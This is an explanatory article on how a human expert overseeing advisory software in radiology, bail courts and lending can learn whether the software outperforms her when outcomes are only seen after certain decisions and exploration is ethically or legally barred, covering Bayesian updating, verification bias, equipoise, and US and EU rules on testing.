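# Learning whether a deployed model beats human experts when experiments are not allowed

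## The problem of judging a machine while using it

In hospitals, courts and banks, software now gives advice on individual cases while a human expert keeps the final decision. The expert reads the advice, forms her own view of the case, and then follows the advice or overrules it. How often she should overrule it depends on whether she or the machine judges better. Even after working with the machine for a long time, she often can't tell which is better, or she settles on the wrong answer. Many of her decisions leave the truth about the case unknown. She also must make the decision that looks best for each patient or defendant, so she can't make a worse-looking one just to see what happens.

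Suppose a radiologist finds a small mass on a mammogram. A program has either flagged it as suspicious or not, and she must decide whether to order a biopsy, which removes a little tissue for a pathologist to examine. In this example, acting means ordering the biopsy.

If the doctor orders a biopsy, she learns from the pathologist whether the program was right, both when she follows its flag and when she overrules it by testing a mass it left unflagged. If the program flags a mass and she overrules it by leaving the mass alone, she gets no evidence on whether she should have. If neither she nor the program sees cause for a biopsy, she also learns nothing, and cannot tell a cancer they both missed from a healthy breast.

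A missed cancer may become apparent later, but that can take years. *Re-stratification of BI-RADS 3/4A breast lesions based on dynamic contrast-enhanced MRI* counted a lesion without a biopsy as benign only after at least 24 months of follow-up imaging. Doctors also seldom biopsy a woman whose scan looks clear. *Optimising screening intervals and BI-RADS management pathways in ultrasound-based breast cancer screening*, which covers Shenzhen from 2018 to 2023, reports 244 biopsies after 337,497 negative examinations, fewer than one in a thousand.

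### A thousand cases

If 200 of 1,000 masses are cancers, and so call for a biopsy, the prevalence, p, is 20%. Prevalence is the share of cases that call for action. Sensitivity is the share of the 200 cancers that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of the other 800 masses that the judge leaves alone. The table uses invented figures to compare the radiologist reading by herself with two machines she might have been given.

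| Who judges | Sensitivity and specificity | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist by herself | 80%, 80% | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Better machine | 90%, 90% | 180 | 20 | 80 | 720 |
| Worse machine | 60%, 60% | 120 | 80 | 320 | 480 |

A flag is much weaker evidence of cancer than one might expect from the sensitivity figure. Cancer is present in 180 of the better machine's 260 flagged cases (69%), and in 120 of the worse machine's 440 (27%).

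Whether 27% is enough to justify a biopsy depends on the action threshold r, the probability of cancer at or above which she acts. In breast radiology, the American College of Radiology's reporting system, BI-RADS, sets an explicit threshold. According to Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, a finding with a probability of cancer above 2% needs a tissue diagnosis, and one at or below 2% (but above zero) needs a follow-up scan in six months. If the threshold depends only on weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the harm of a needless biopsy, a 2% threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 49 times as bad.

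With a threshold that low, most biopsies find no cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a single-centre analysis of 1,083 biopsied findings in the low-suspicion class called 4A, of which about 8.8% were malignant. So a sensible machine can produce many visible false alarms, roughly ten for every cancer in that class, while the cancers it misses go unseen. The invented cases in the table use a more convenient threshold of 25%, which means counting one missed cancer as three times as bad as one needless biopsy.

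### Belief as a running total

Suppose the radiologist knows that she has one of the two machines in the table and thinks they are equally likely. She can use Bayes' rule to update this belief after a new observation. She multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by the probability of the observation with the better machine divided by its probability with the worse one.

If a biopsy finds cancer in a mass that the machine had flagged, her belief that she has the better machine rises from 50% to 60%. The better machine flags 90% of cancers and the worse one 60%, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1.5:1. If the machine had not flagged the mass, the odds would have dropped to 1:4 and her belief to 20%, because the better machine misses 10% of cancers and the worse one misses 40%.

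A long series of cases is easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then becomes addition. Log-odds of zero mean a belief of 50%, positive values favour the better machine, and negative values favour the worse one. In this example, each confirmed success of the machine adds 0.41 and each confirmed error subtracts 1.39, so it takes between three and four successes to offset one error.

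The average change per case is the drift. If the radiologist learned the truth in every case, the better machine, which is right nine times in ten, would give a drift of 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 1.39, or about +0.23. The worse machine would give about −0.31. A drift of +0.23 moves her belief from 50% to 99% in about twenty cases. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a supervisor much like her and confirm that her belief ends up at the right answer when she sees the truth in every case. Her belief can go wrong when some cases drop out of the sum, because those cases are not a random selection.

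### Exploring and exploiting

The radiologist could find out what she has been missing by ordering biopsies for a random handful of the masses she would otherwise leave alone. Researchers call this exploration: choosing an option that looks worse for the present case in order to learn something useful for later ones. Exploitation is using what she already knows to do her best for the patient in front of her. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) point out in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that it may be unethical to give a patient anything other than the treatment that looks best for that patient. Exploration is unfair because the person in the present case carries the risk and most of the benefit goes to people who come later, as Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) observe in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. The law may also forbid it, a possibility that *Greedy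 Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) raises for medical decisions in particular.

A decision maker is called greedy if they always take the option that looks best for the present case and never explore. The term is not a criticism, since a conscientious radiologist is greedy out of duty to her patient.

The choice that looks best to her, however, depends on what she believes about the machine. Suppose she finds a mass suspicious but the machine does not flag it. Suppose too that her mistakes and the machine's are independent, both among cancers and among harmless masses. In the table she finds 320 masses suspicious, half of them cancers. The better machine would leave 160 of these unflagged, of which 16 (10%) would be cancers. The worse machine would also leave 160 unflagged, but 64 (40%) would be cancers. If the threshold for a biopsy is 25%, a radiologist who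 is confident that she has the better machine sends the woman home, and one who is confident that she has the worse machine orders the biopsy. Her belief about the machine therefore determines whether she gets new evidence about it, because that evidence comes from the biopsy.

### Which decision brings out the truth

Radiology is one instance of a wider pattern, selective verification, in which the truth about a case can be learned only if someone made a particular decision. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, after *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). In that paper's leading example, whether a defendant would return for trial can be observed only if a judge releases the defendant. The decision maker's prior information is usually complete. A lender has every applicant's financial history but sees repayment only from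 those who got the money, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) note in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same structure in hiring, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where some outcomes are discovered only for families that an agency decides to investigate.

| Field | To act is to | Decision that reveals the truth | What comes out | What stays unknown |
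|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast imaging | order a biopsy | biopsy (acting) | whether the mass is cancer | cancers among the masses left alone |
| Pretrial court | detain, or set cash bail | release (not acting) | whether the defendant misses court or commits a new crime | how the others would have behaved if released |
| Lending | grant the loan | loan granted (acting) | repayment or default | whether refused applicants would have repaid |
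| Hiring | hire | hiring (acting) | performance in the job | how rejected candidates would have done |
| Child welfare | open an investigation | investigation (acting) | some outcomes, such as placement in foster care | the same outcomes in cases screened out |

Court is the exception among these settings because a judge finds out whether a defendant needed to be detained only by releasing him, whereas a doctor finds out whether a patient has cancer by ordering a biopsy. A doctor who biopsied everybody would eventually know how accurate she and the machine were, but she would do her patients terrible harm. A judge who detained everybody would never see any of his mistakes. The errors that stay hidden are therefore missed cancers in the clinic and needless detentions in court.

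A cancer is there whether or not anyone looks for it, but a bail decision depends by law on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, as Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. If the judge detains the defendant, that behaviour never takes place, so it cannot be observed later.

The most important cases for comparing a human with a machine are those where they disagree, but selective verification provides outcomes for only one of the two kinds of disagreement. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a graduate student for a company that wanted to automate its small loans. When the program would have refused a loan that an officer granted, the company could use the repayment records to check who was right. But when an officer refused a loan that the program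 would have granted, there was no repayment record, so the company could not check whether the program was right to be more generous, which it needed to know if it wanted to lend to more people.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the recommendations of a risk-scoring formula. In 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the recommendation. When the two disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, releasing the defendant without cash bail in 195 cases where the formula called for it and setting cash bail in 89 where the formula would have released the defendant without it. Only the 195 cases can show whether the formula's caution was justified, because those defendants were released without cash bail. Some defendants do pay their bail and go free, but their behavior doesn't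 show what they would have done with no money at stake.

### Three obstacles that people confuse

Three obstacles can keep a supervisor from learning whether her machine is better than human experts. She may never see the truth after some decisions, she may misread the cases where she does see it, and she may not be allowed to choose a decision in order to learn from it. These obstacles often occur together, which is probably why people treat them as one, but each can prevent learning on its own and needs its own remedy.

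The truth is hidden because the data lack some outcomes. A bank's old loan files record repayment only for the loans its officers granted. If two programs agree about all of those loans and differ only about the ones the officers refused, the files fit both programs equally well. Even a flawless statistician with no client to protect could not use the files to tell which program is more accurate.

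Verification bias is a common misreading of results when the truth is known for only some cases. Someone judges accuracy from those verified cases alone, as if they were all the cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (a sensitivity of 91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people (a specificity of 58%).

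Suppose instead that the biopsied patients were typical of everyone with the same scan result. Then about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease. Sensitivity becomes 57% and specificity 91%, nearly the reverse of the earlier figures. These estimates are still shaky, because doctors presumably had some reason for biopsying those 40 people with normal scans, and nobody knows how many of the other 360 have the disease. Calculating accuracy from only the patients whose disease status was checked causes verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this bias in 54% of them.

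A supervisor can also misjudge a machine when nothing is hidden. If the radiologist has the better machine in the table and sees the truth in every case, but gives each of the machine's errors three times the weight that Bayes' rule allows, the drift falls from +0.23 to about −0.05. She then becomes steadily more certain that she has the worse machine. There is some evidence that people weigh machine advice oddly. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who got advice from an opaque algorithm tended to stick to their earlier view. Their response depended on how confident they were and on whether the advice agreed with them. The participants never learned the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback would have corrected this tendency.

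A ban on exploration can keep a decision maker from finding the better option even when she sees the result of every decision and records it correctly. In an example that Slivkins and colleagues call a classic, a greedy chooser, who always picks the option with the higher average so far, has tried each of two options once. The better option happened to fail and the other happened to succeed. She never tries the better option again, because its average stays at zero while the other's first success keeps its average above zero. If she knew the sum of the two success rates, however, every trial of one option would also be evidence about the other, and she would find the better one.

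## What law and medical ethics forbid a supervisor to try

Let q be the supervisor's estimate of the probability that a case calls for action, based on everything she knows, including the machine's advice. A greedy supervisor acts only when q reaches her threshold r. A radiologist would explore by ordering a biopsy when q is far below r, and a judge would explore by freeing a defendant when q is above r.

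Law and professional ethics strictly limit what a supervisor does at a given q, but they are much looser about the information she uses to arrive at q. So most lawful ways of testing a machine on live cases vary what she sees and let her decide as she thinks best.

### Treatment and research

Doctors who take the World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, pledge to put their patient's health and well-being first. Under the association's code for medical research, the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers likewise may not put the pursuit of knowledge above the rights and interests of the people they study. So a radiologist who thinks a biopsy is wrong for a woman may not order it to learn about the program, though she may learn from biopsies she orders for the patient's own sake.

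American rules depend on whether a supervisor is treating patients or doing research. The distinction comes from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1978. The commission defined practice as what a professional does solely for the good of an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as testing a hypothesis to produce knowledge that holds beyond the case. An unusual treatment is not research merely because it is unusual. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this distinction a "segregation model" because it sorts activities into two sets that do not overlap. A supervisor who cares for her patients while systematically recording when the model is right or wrong seems to be doing both. The commission said that an ethics committee should review any activity with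 an element of research.

The Common Rule, which many US federal agencies share, gave the distinction legal force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 46.102* (2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and expressly includes testing and evaluation. Whether work counts as research therefore depends on its purpose, not on its effect on patients. A hospital that audits its own program to decide whether to renew the licence can usually treat the work as quality control. If it sets out to tell other hospitals how good the program is, it is doing research.

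The Common Rule requires researchers to get approval from an institutional review board, which is an ethics committee, and informed consent from the people they study. Nobody may spend federal funds on human research that breaks the rule, as Health Information & the Law explains. The agencies that revised the rule decided not to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A clinic that pays for its own test may therefore fall outside the Common Rule, although the rules on medical devices may still apply.

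A review board can waive consent if the study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm the participants' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination. Putting a needle into a mass that nobody finds suspicious clearly exceeds that level. Hiding the program's output on half of the screens might be within it if radiologists were reading scans well without the program a month earlier.

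Consent widens a supervisor's choices, but the board must also find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. Consent alone therefore can't make a pointless biopsy permissible, even if the patient is willing to have it for the sake of science.

### Equipoise

The usual defence of randomised trials is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Assigning treatment by chance instead of by the doctor's judgment looks like a clear breach of the duty to the patient. But if nobody has good reason to prefer either treatment, the patient loses nothing by random assignment.

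In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that this defence is very fragile if it depends on the individual doctor. One doctor's evidence is hardly ever exactly balanced, he wrote, and a hunch or a single early result is enough to tip it. He proposed a test he called clinical equipoise, which is met when the expert community honestly disagrees about which treatment is preferable. A doctor who prefers one treatment may then still offer her patient a place in a trial, because equally competent colleagues would choose the other. Freedman also required that the trial be able to settle the disagreement.

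Freedman's version of equipoise relaxes the greedy rule by letting a doctor randomise a case if competent colleagues would put q on different sides of r, or would disagree about r itself. If equipoise depended on the doctor's own opinion, she could randomise only where q equals r, which almost never happens.

However, it does not help with a mass that the radiologist, the machine and all her colleagues would leave alone. Because they agree, there is no equipoise, and this group includes the cancers that everyone misses. A new program cannot create equipoise just by flagging a mass, because Freedman's test concerns what clinicians think. They would first have to be divided about whether such a program's flags deserve attention.

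Some bioethicists reject the equipoise requirement altogether. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003) that it wrongly applies the ethics of treatment to research, where the duty is to avoid exploiting people. They would permit some trials that Freedman would not, but they too require consent and reasonable risk, so their view does not justify a supervisor exploring on her own initiative.

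### Unproven devices

Software that analyses medical images to find disease is a medical device in American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates studies of unproven devices no matter who pays for them. If a device could seriously endanger patients, the study needs approval from both the FDA and the review board. Otherwise, the board's approval is enough. Both kinds of study normally require consent, though since 2024 boards have been able to waive it for studies of minimal risk.

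One exemption in these regulations closely matches a supervisor's situation. A study of a non-invasive diagnostic device can be exempt from most of the requirements if nobody uses the result as a diagnosis without confirming it by an established method. The radiologist may therefore look at an unproven program's output, but she may not rely on it alone. If she found a mass suspicious but sent the woman home solely because the program had not flagged it, the exemption would not cover her. This gives her a reason to order the biopsy, which would also show whether the mass is cancerous.

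Once the FDA has cleared the program and a supervisor uses it as labelled, the rules on investigational devices no longer restrict her. She still has a duty to the patient, and she must follow the research rules if she is collecting data for others. European law is broadly similar. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires ethical review and informed consent for clinical investigations of unproven devices.

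### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has separate rules for overseeing high-risk systems and for testing them on real people. After an amendment in 2026, the two sets of rules take effect on very different dates.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. She must also be free to disregard or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system. A trial that required her to follow the machine would be hard to reconcile with this, so Article 14 in effect limits live comparisons to people working alone against people working with the machine.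 Effective oversight also depends on somebody being able to tell her the system's limitations, because under selective verification her own cases may never reveal them.

American law has no general rule of this kind. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images.

Articles 60 and 61 cover testing in real-world conditions before a system goes on the market. The provider must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or ignore the system's predictions and recommendations. Any ethical review that other laws require still applies.

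Under Article 61, participants must give their consent freely and in advance. They must know the purpose and duration of the test, that they may refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Law enforcement may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the person.

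Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III of the Act, among them credit scoring, hiring and the courts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission proposed in November 2025, extended it to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. The amendment did not change the consent rules of Article 61 or the text of Article 14.

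The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A radiologist in a private clinic could therefore supervise an older program for many years without Article 14 applying to it. The EU's data protection law already partly fills this gap by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone.

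Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. That article is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 60 neither permits nor forbids tests of a program already on sale, so a hospital that wants to compare such a program with its own doctors has to look to medical research law and data protection law.

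### Why a judge may not detain or release to learn

Bail law restricts a judge's reasons as well as his decisions. Under the federal Bail Reform Act, a federal judge must release a defendant on a promise to return unless the promise would not reasonably secure the defendant's appearance in court or the release would endanger someone. If a promise isn't enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that would be. He may order detention only after a hearing, and only if no conditions would be enough. State laws differ in detail.

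The Supreme Court held in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951) that bail must rest on standards relevant to securing the return of the particular defendant. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987) it upheld detention for dangerousness, but called liberty the norm and detention before trial a "carefully limited exception". Neither decision recognises testing a risk formula as a legitimate purpose. The main due process objection to detaining people at random is that a defendant can use his hearing to dispute the claim that he is dangerous, but cannot dispute a random assignment. The European Convention on Human Rights also rules out detention for research, because research is not among the permissible grounds it lists.

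The law also limits whom judges can release. A federal judge who finds that no release conditions would protect the public must order detention, so the judge may not release the defendant to test the model's prediction.

A separate argument, from equal treatment, is that chance should not send one defendant home and another to jail when the two are alike in every relevant respect. *Is Experimental Design Constitutional?* (Latzer and Kirby, 1980) presents this complaint about the arbitrariness of random selection, and another that experiments deny some people equal access to a treatment. It then argues against these complaints, partly on the basis of what the justice system is obliged to provide. That reply may hold for a counselling programme, but it is hard to extend to liberty, which the state must not take away without a proper reason.

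### What the Federal Judicial Center accepted in 1981

In 1978, Chief Justice Warren Burger appointed a committee of judges, lawyers and scholars to consider when courts, prisons and probation offices may run experiments. Its report, the Federal Judicial Center's *Experimentation in the Law* (1981), is not binding and predates today's machine advice. It is still useful because the committee neither ruled out randomisation nor approved it without scrutiny.

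The committee set four conditions for considering an experiment. Present practice must need improvement or be of doubtful value. There must be serious uncertainty about the proposed change. There must be no other practical way, such as a simulation, to resolve that uncertainty. And the officials must intend to use the answer. A supervisor should therefore exhaust the past records, and any other method that leaves decisions untouched, before asking to interfere with a live case.

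Consent does less to justify an experiment in a court than in a hospital. People do not choose to be defendants, and a measure the court will later impose on everyone is hard to test on volunteers. The committee's example is a halfway house for prisoners nearing release. If prisoners may enter it early by agreeing to random assignment, many will agree just to get out of prison, so their consent is not fully voluntary. The committee thought this consent still made the experiment less harmful.

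The committee's hardest case was a juvenile court that already sent repeat offenders to either weekly psychotherapy or paid community work to compensate victims. The judges did not know which programme worked better, and an analysis of old records had been inconclusive because different kinds of offender had gone into each. The committee thought the court could probably not justify randomising all of these offenders, since for many of them the judge clearly favoured one programme. It thought the court might justify randomising only the offenders about whom the judge was in real doubt, if the results were likely to improve later decisions, but it urged extreme caution.

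The committee did not accept that doubtful decisions are already as good as random. It held that the good-faith attempt to fit a decision to the individual has a value of its own, even if the results look random, and that a court needs a substantial justification for giving it up. By this reasoning, a supervisor whose decisions are no better than chance still may not be replaced by random assignment without such a justification.

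I think the juvenile court example does not justify randomising detention in borderline cases, because bail law already settles doubtful cases. The government has to prove that detention is necessary, and if it fails, the defendant goes free. The juvenile judges had no legal rule for which programme to choose when in doubt.

The committee held that an experiment that forces substantial suffering on some people and spares others must be justifiable by its benefits to those who suffer, however much others might gain. No benefit can justify a significant risk of permanent harm to people who have no choice about taking part. The committee also held that an official who could not lawfully adopt a measure for everyone may not try it on a few. Even an official who could may need approval from higher up, because treating similar people differently goes beyond adopting the measure.

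Changing only the information a judge receives is a much smaller intervention. The judge still makes an individual decision about each defendant, and the experiment determines only whether the file includes a risk score. The court in Dane County later tested its risk formula this way.

Officials would still have to justify keeping an experiment secret. The committee considered it deception to leave people unaware that they were part of one. It would tolerate this in a trial of different kinds of traffic ticket, where the stakes were small and telling drivers could have spoiled the result, but it was far more doubtful where someone's liberty was at stake.

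### Which tests remain

The table sorts the possible tests by what the rules leave to the supervisor. It simplifies, since hospitals, courts and countries differ.

| Test | What the supervisor still decides | In medicine | In a criminal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the worse-looking option for one person in order to learn | Everything, but for the wrong reason | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Randomised decisions | Nothing, once a case is in the trial | Allowed with ethics approval and consent, where experts disagree | Forbidden for detention; conceivable for lesser measures in cases of real doubt, with high-level approval |
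| Randomised advice | Every case, with or without the machine's output | Allowed with ethics approval, and with consent unless the board waives it | Allowed with the approval of the responsible authority, often without consent |
| Hidden running | Every case, without the machine's output | Usually allowed after a review, often without consent | Usually allowed if the court grants access to its data |
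| Review of past records | Nothing, since the cases are over | Freely allowed within privacy law | Freely allowed within privacy law |

Randomising which doctors see a model's advice is acceptable only while it is unclear whether the advice helps, a condition called equipoise. If good evidence showed that radiologists miss fewer cancers with the model, hiding its output from half of them would deprive their patients of that benefit.

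Hidden running, or a silent trial, doesn't change any decisions, so the remaining risks mostly concern privacy. European law may be stricter than the size of the risk suggests. Running a program silently on live patients before it is on the market could well count as testing in real-world conditions, and the provider would then need each patient's consent under Article 61.

Past records are the easiest to use. The Common Rule exempts much research on existing records if the researchers record the data in a form that does not readily identify anyone. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* notes that some record-keeping by criminal justice agencies does not count as research. But this exclusion is limited to certain criminal justice and investigative purposes, so an academic study of a bail formula may well fall outside it.

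### Is untested practice an experiment too?

In 1975 the paediatrician Richard Smithells complained that he needed permission to give a new drug to half of his patients, but not to give it to all of them. Likewise, a hospital can buy a program that advises radiologists and switch it on for all of them, but it needs an ethics committee's approval to switch it on for a random half to find out whether it helps. Critics of the rules conclude that the hospital is experimenting on its patients in both cases, and that it will learn nothing from them in the first.

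Officials facing a proposed change can keep what they have, adopt the change untested, or run an experiment. The Federal Judicial Center's committee insisted on weighing the harms of all three. It warned that without an experiment, a court may find out too late that it has adopted something worse.

Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested whether the public shares the double standard. Their *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019) covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce catheter infections. Some participants read that he prints safety precautions on the back of every doctor's badge, others that he hangs them on posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one of the two methods to see which saves more lives. People often judged the experiment inappropriate even though they found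 either policy acceptable when applied to everyone. Education and scientific literacy made no difference, and relevant professionals reacted the same way. Some participants seemed to believe that experts should already know what works, and some that only an experiment requires consent, but no single reason fully explained the effect.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose one person rates the badge 5 and the poster 2, and another rates them the other way round. Each policy then averages 3.5. If both rate the experiment the same as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 2 and looks less popular than either policy. Patrick Heck and colleagues, including Meyer, answered in 2020 by having the same people rate the policies and the experiment. Many still rated the experiment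 below the policy they liked less. Nina Mazar and colleagues reported in 2023 that the aversion did not appear to generalise. Some people do seem to object to some experiments of this kind, but it is unsettled how many do and to which experiments.

A survey can't show whether the objection is right, but there is a decent argument that it sometimes is. A patient who agrees to treatment expects the doctor to choose for her benefit. Even if the doctor chooses badly, the choice is meant to help this patient, and she can ask for the reasons behind it, which she can't do when a coin flip decides. If patients came to suspect that some biopsies were done so the hospital could learn from them, they might refuse the ones they needed.

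This reply is convincing about randomised biopsies and detentions but much weaker about advice. A hospital that turns on an untested program for everybody doesn't tailor anything to the individual patient, and it seldom asks for her consent. If the hospital instead gives the program to a random half of its radiologists, every patient still has a doctor who decides for her benefit. The hospital can protect her trust by announcing the comparison, which also gives her a chance to object.

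## How a supervisor's belief about the machine moves from case to case

A supervisor who is not allowed to experiment still learns the truth in the cases where she acts for the person's own sake. De Véricourt and Gurkan (*Management Science*, online May 2023, in print January 2026) used a mathematical model to study whether she can learn from those cases if the machine is better than she is. The answer depends mainly on how often action is needed. She may go back and forth forever about a good machine if action is rarely needed, and she may become certain that a bad machine is good if action is usually needed.

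### The model

Cases arrive one at a time, and each calls for action with probability p. The supervisor and the machine each judge whether to act, yes or no. As in the earlier example, her errors are independent of the machine's. She combines the two answers by Bayes' rule into q, the probability that the case calls for action, and acts if q is at least r. She learns whether the case called for action only if she acts; otherwise, her belief about the machine doesn't change.

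The machine is either the better type or the worse type, and its type never changes. The supervisor knows how accurate each type would be, how accurate she is, and how common the condition is, but not which type she has. Her belief, b, is the probability she assigns to having the better type.

"Better" means that a supervisor who knew she had this machine should follow it whenever the two of them disagreed, and "worse" means that she should follow her own judgement. (De Véricourt and Gurkan also study a variant in which the two judges have complementary skills.) They also assume that either judge's answer would be enough to settle the decision if it were the only one available. For the radiologist with 20% prevalence and the invented accuracies given earlier, these conditions all hold if her threshold is between about 14% and 27%. They do not all hold at the 2% threshold of BI-RADS, because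 about 6% of the masses she clears by herself are cancers, so she could not rely on her own judgement to clear any of them.

Real supervisors know much less than the supervisor described here. Nobody tells a radiologist that her program is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and programs change with every update. Most of these simplifications make learning easier, because the supervisor has one yes-or-no question to answer and all the background figures she needs. But she is also assumed to draw no conclusion from the cases she couldn't confirm, which makes learning harder. The failures below depend on this assumption, because a supervisor who used those cases correctly would learn the truth.

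### When she overrules the machine

If the supervisor and the machine agree, she does what they both recommend. If they disagree, her decision depends on b.

Write α for sensitivity and β for specificity, with H for the human, B for the better machine and W for the worse one. Suppose she finds a case suspicious and the machine does not flag it. Then

q = p·α_H·m ÷ [p·α_H·m + (1 − p)·(1 − β_H)·s]

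Here m = b(1 − α_B) + (1 − b)(1 − α_W), which is the chance, as far as she knows, that the machine misses a case needing action. Likewise s = bβ_B + (1 − b)β_W, the chance that it correctly leaves alone a case that doesn't. As b rises, m falls and s rises, so the machine's silence counts for more and q drops. Setting q equal to r and solving for b gives the belief at which she changes her mind:

b⁻ = [k(1 − α_W) − β_W] ÷ [k(α_B − α_W) + β_B − β_W], where k = [p(1 − r) ÷ r(1 − p)] × [α_H ÷ (1 − β_H)]

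At or below b⁻ she overrules the machine's silence and acts on her own suspicion. Above it she lets the suspicion go.

When the machine flags a case that she would have left alone, the same steps lead to another threshold:

b⁺ = [(1 − β_W) − jα_W] ÷ [j(α_B − α_W) + β_B − β_W], where j = [p(1 − r) ÷ r(1 − p)] × [(1 − α_H) ÷ β_H]

At or above b⁺ she acts on the machine's flag. Below it she overrules the flag.

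For the radiologist, with p at 20% and r at 25%, b⁻ is 0.50 and b⁺ is about 0.81. If her belief is 60%, she drops her own suspicions when the machine does not flag a mass, but she does not yet trust a flag on a mass that looks harmless to her. She therefore orders a biopsy only if she finds the mass suspicious and the machine flags it. If her threshold were 15%, b⁺ would be about 0.46 and b⁻ about 0.83, and for beliefs in between she would order a biopsy if she found the mass suspicious or the machine flagged it.

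The two thresholds coincide when r equals p, so the rest of the example uses r = p. She then acts exactly when the evidence in the case makes action more likely to be needed than it was beforehand. Since she and the machine are each equally good at both kinds of case, she follows whichever of them she expects to be right more often. She is right 80% of the time, and she expects the machine to be right with probability 0.9b + 0.6(1 − b). That exceeds 0.8 when her belief b is above 2/3, so the machine's answer decides the case above that point and hers decides it below.

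### What a confirmed case adds

After the supervisor acts and learns the truth, she adjusts her log-odds by an amount that depends on the truth and the machine's answer.

| Truth about the case | Machine's answer | Change in her log-odds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action was needed | flagged | ln(α_B ÷ α_W) | +0.41 |
| Action was needed | not flagged | ln[(1 − α_B) ÷ (1 − α_W)] | −1.39 |
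| Action was not needed | flagged | ln[(1 − β_B) ÷ (1 − β_W)] | −1.39 |
| Action was not needed | not flagged | ln(β_B ÷ β_W) | +0.41 |
| Unknown, because she didn't act | either | none | 0 |

Suppose a radiologist's belief in the machine starts at 50%. After she sees it proved right twice, her odds are 2.25 to 1, or a belief of 69%, and she follows the machine. If its next flag is a false alarm, her belief falls to 36% and she goes back to her own judgement. She then needs to see four confirmed successes in a row before her belief rises above 2/3 again.

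The problem comes from the last row. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, the two researchers' business school, says that in this case there is "no change in trust". The missing cases are not a random sample, because which cases are missing depends on whom she follows, and that depends on her belief.

### Two supervisors whose belief changes nothing

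De Véricourt and Gurkan first analyse two simpler supervisors, one who always follows her own judgement and one who always follows the machine. Both keep track of their belief about the machine, but neither uses it to make decisions.

A radiologist who always follows herself orders 320 biopsies in 1,000 masses. The better machine is correct on 288 of the 320 and wrong on 32, whether or not it flagged them. The successes add about 117 to her log-odds and the errors subtract about 44, for a net gain of about 72 and a drift of +0.072 per case. The worse machine would be correct on 192 and wrong on 128, for a drift of −0.100, so her belief moves towards the truth with either machine.

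This happens at any prevalence. By Gibbs' inequality, if observations come from one of two known distributions, the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the true distribution to their probability under the false one is positive on average. The inequality applies here because the supervisor's decision to order a biopsy does not depend on the machine's answer, so she can observe every kind of correct and incorrect answer among the masses she tests.

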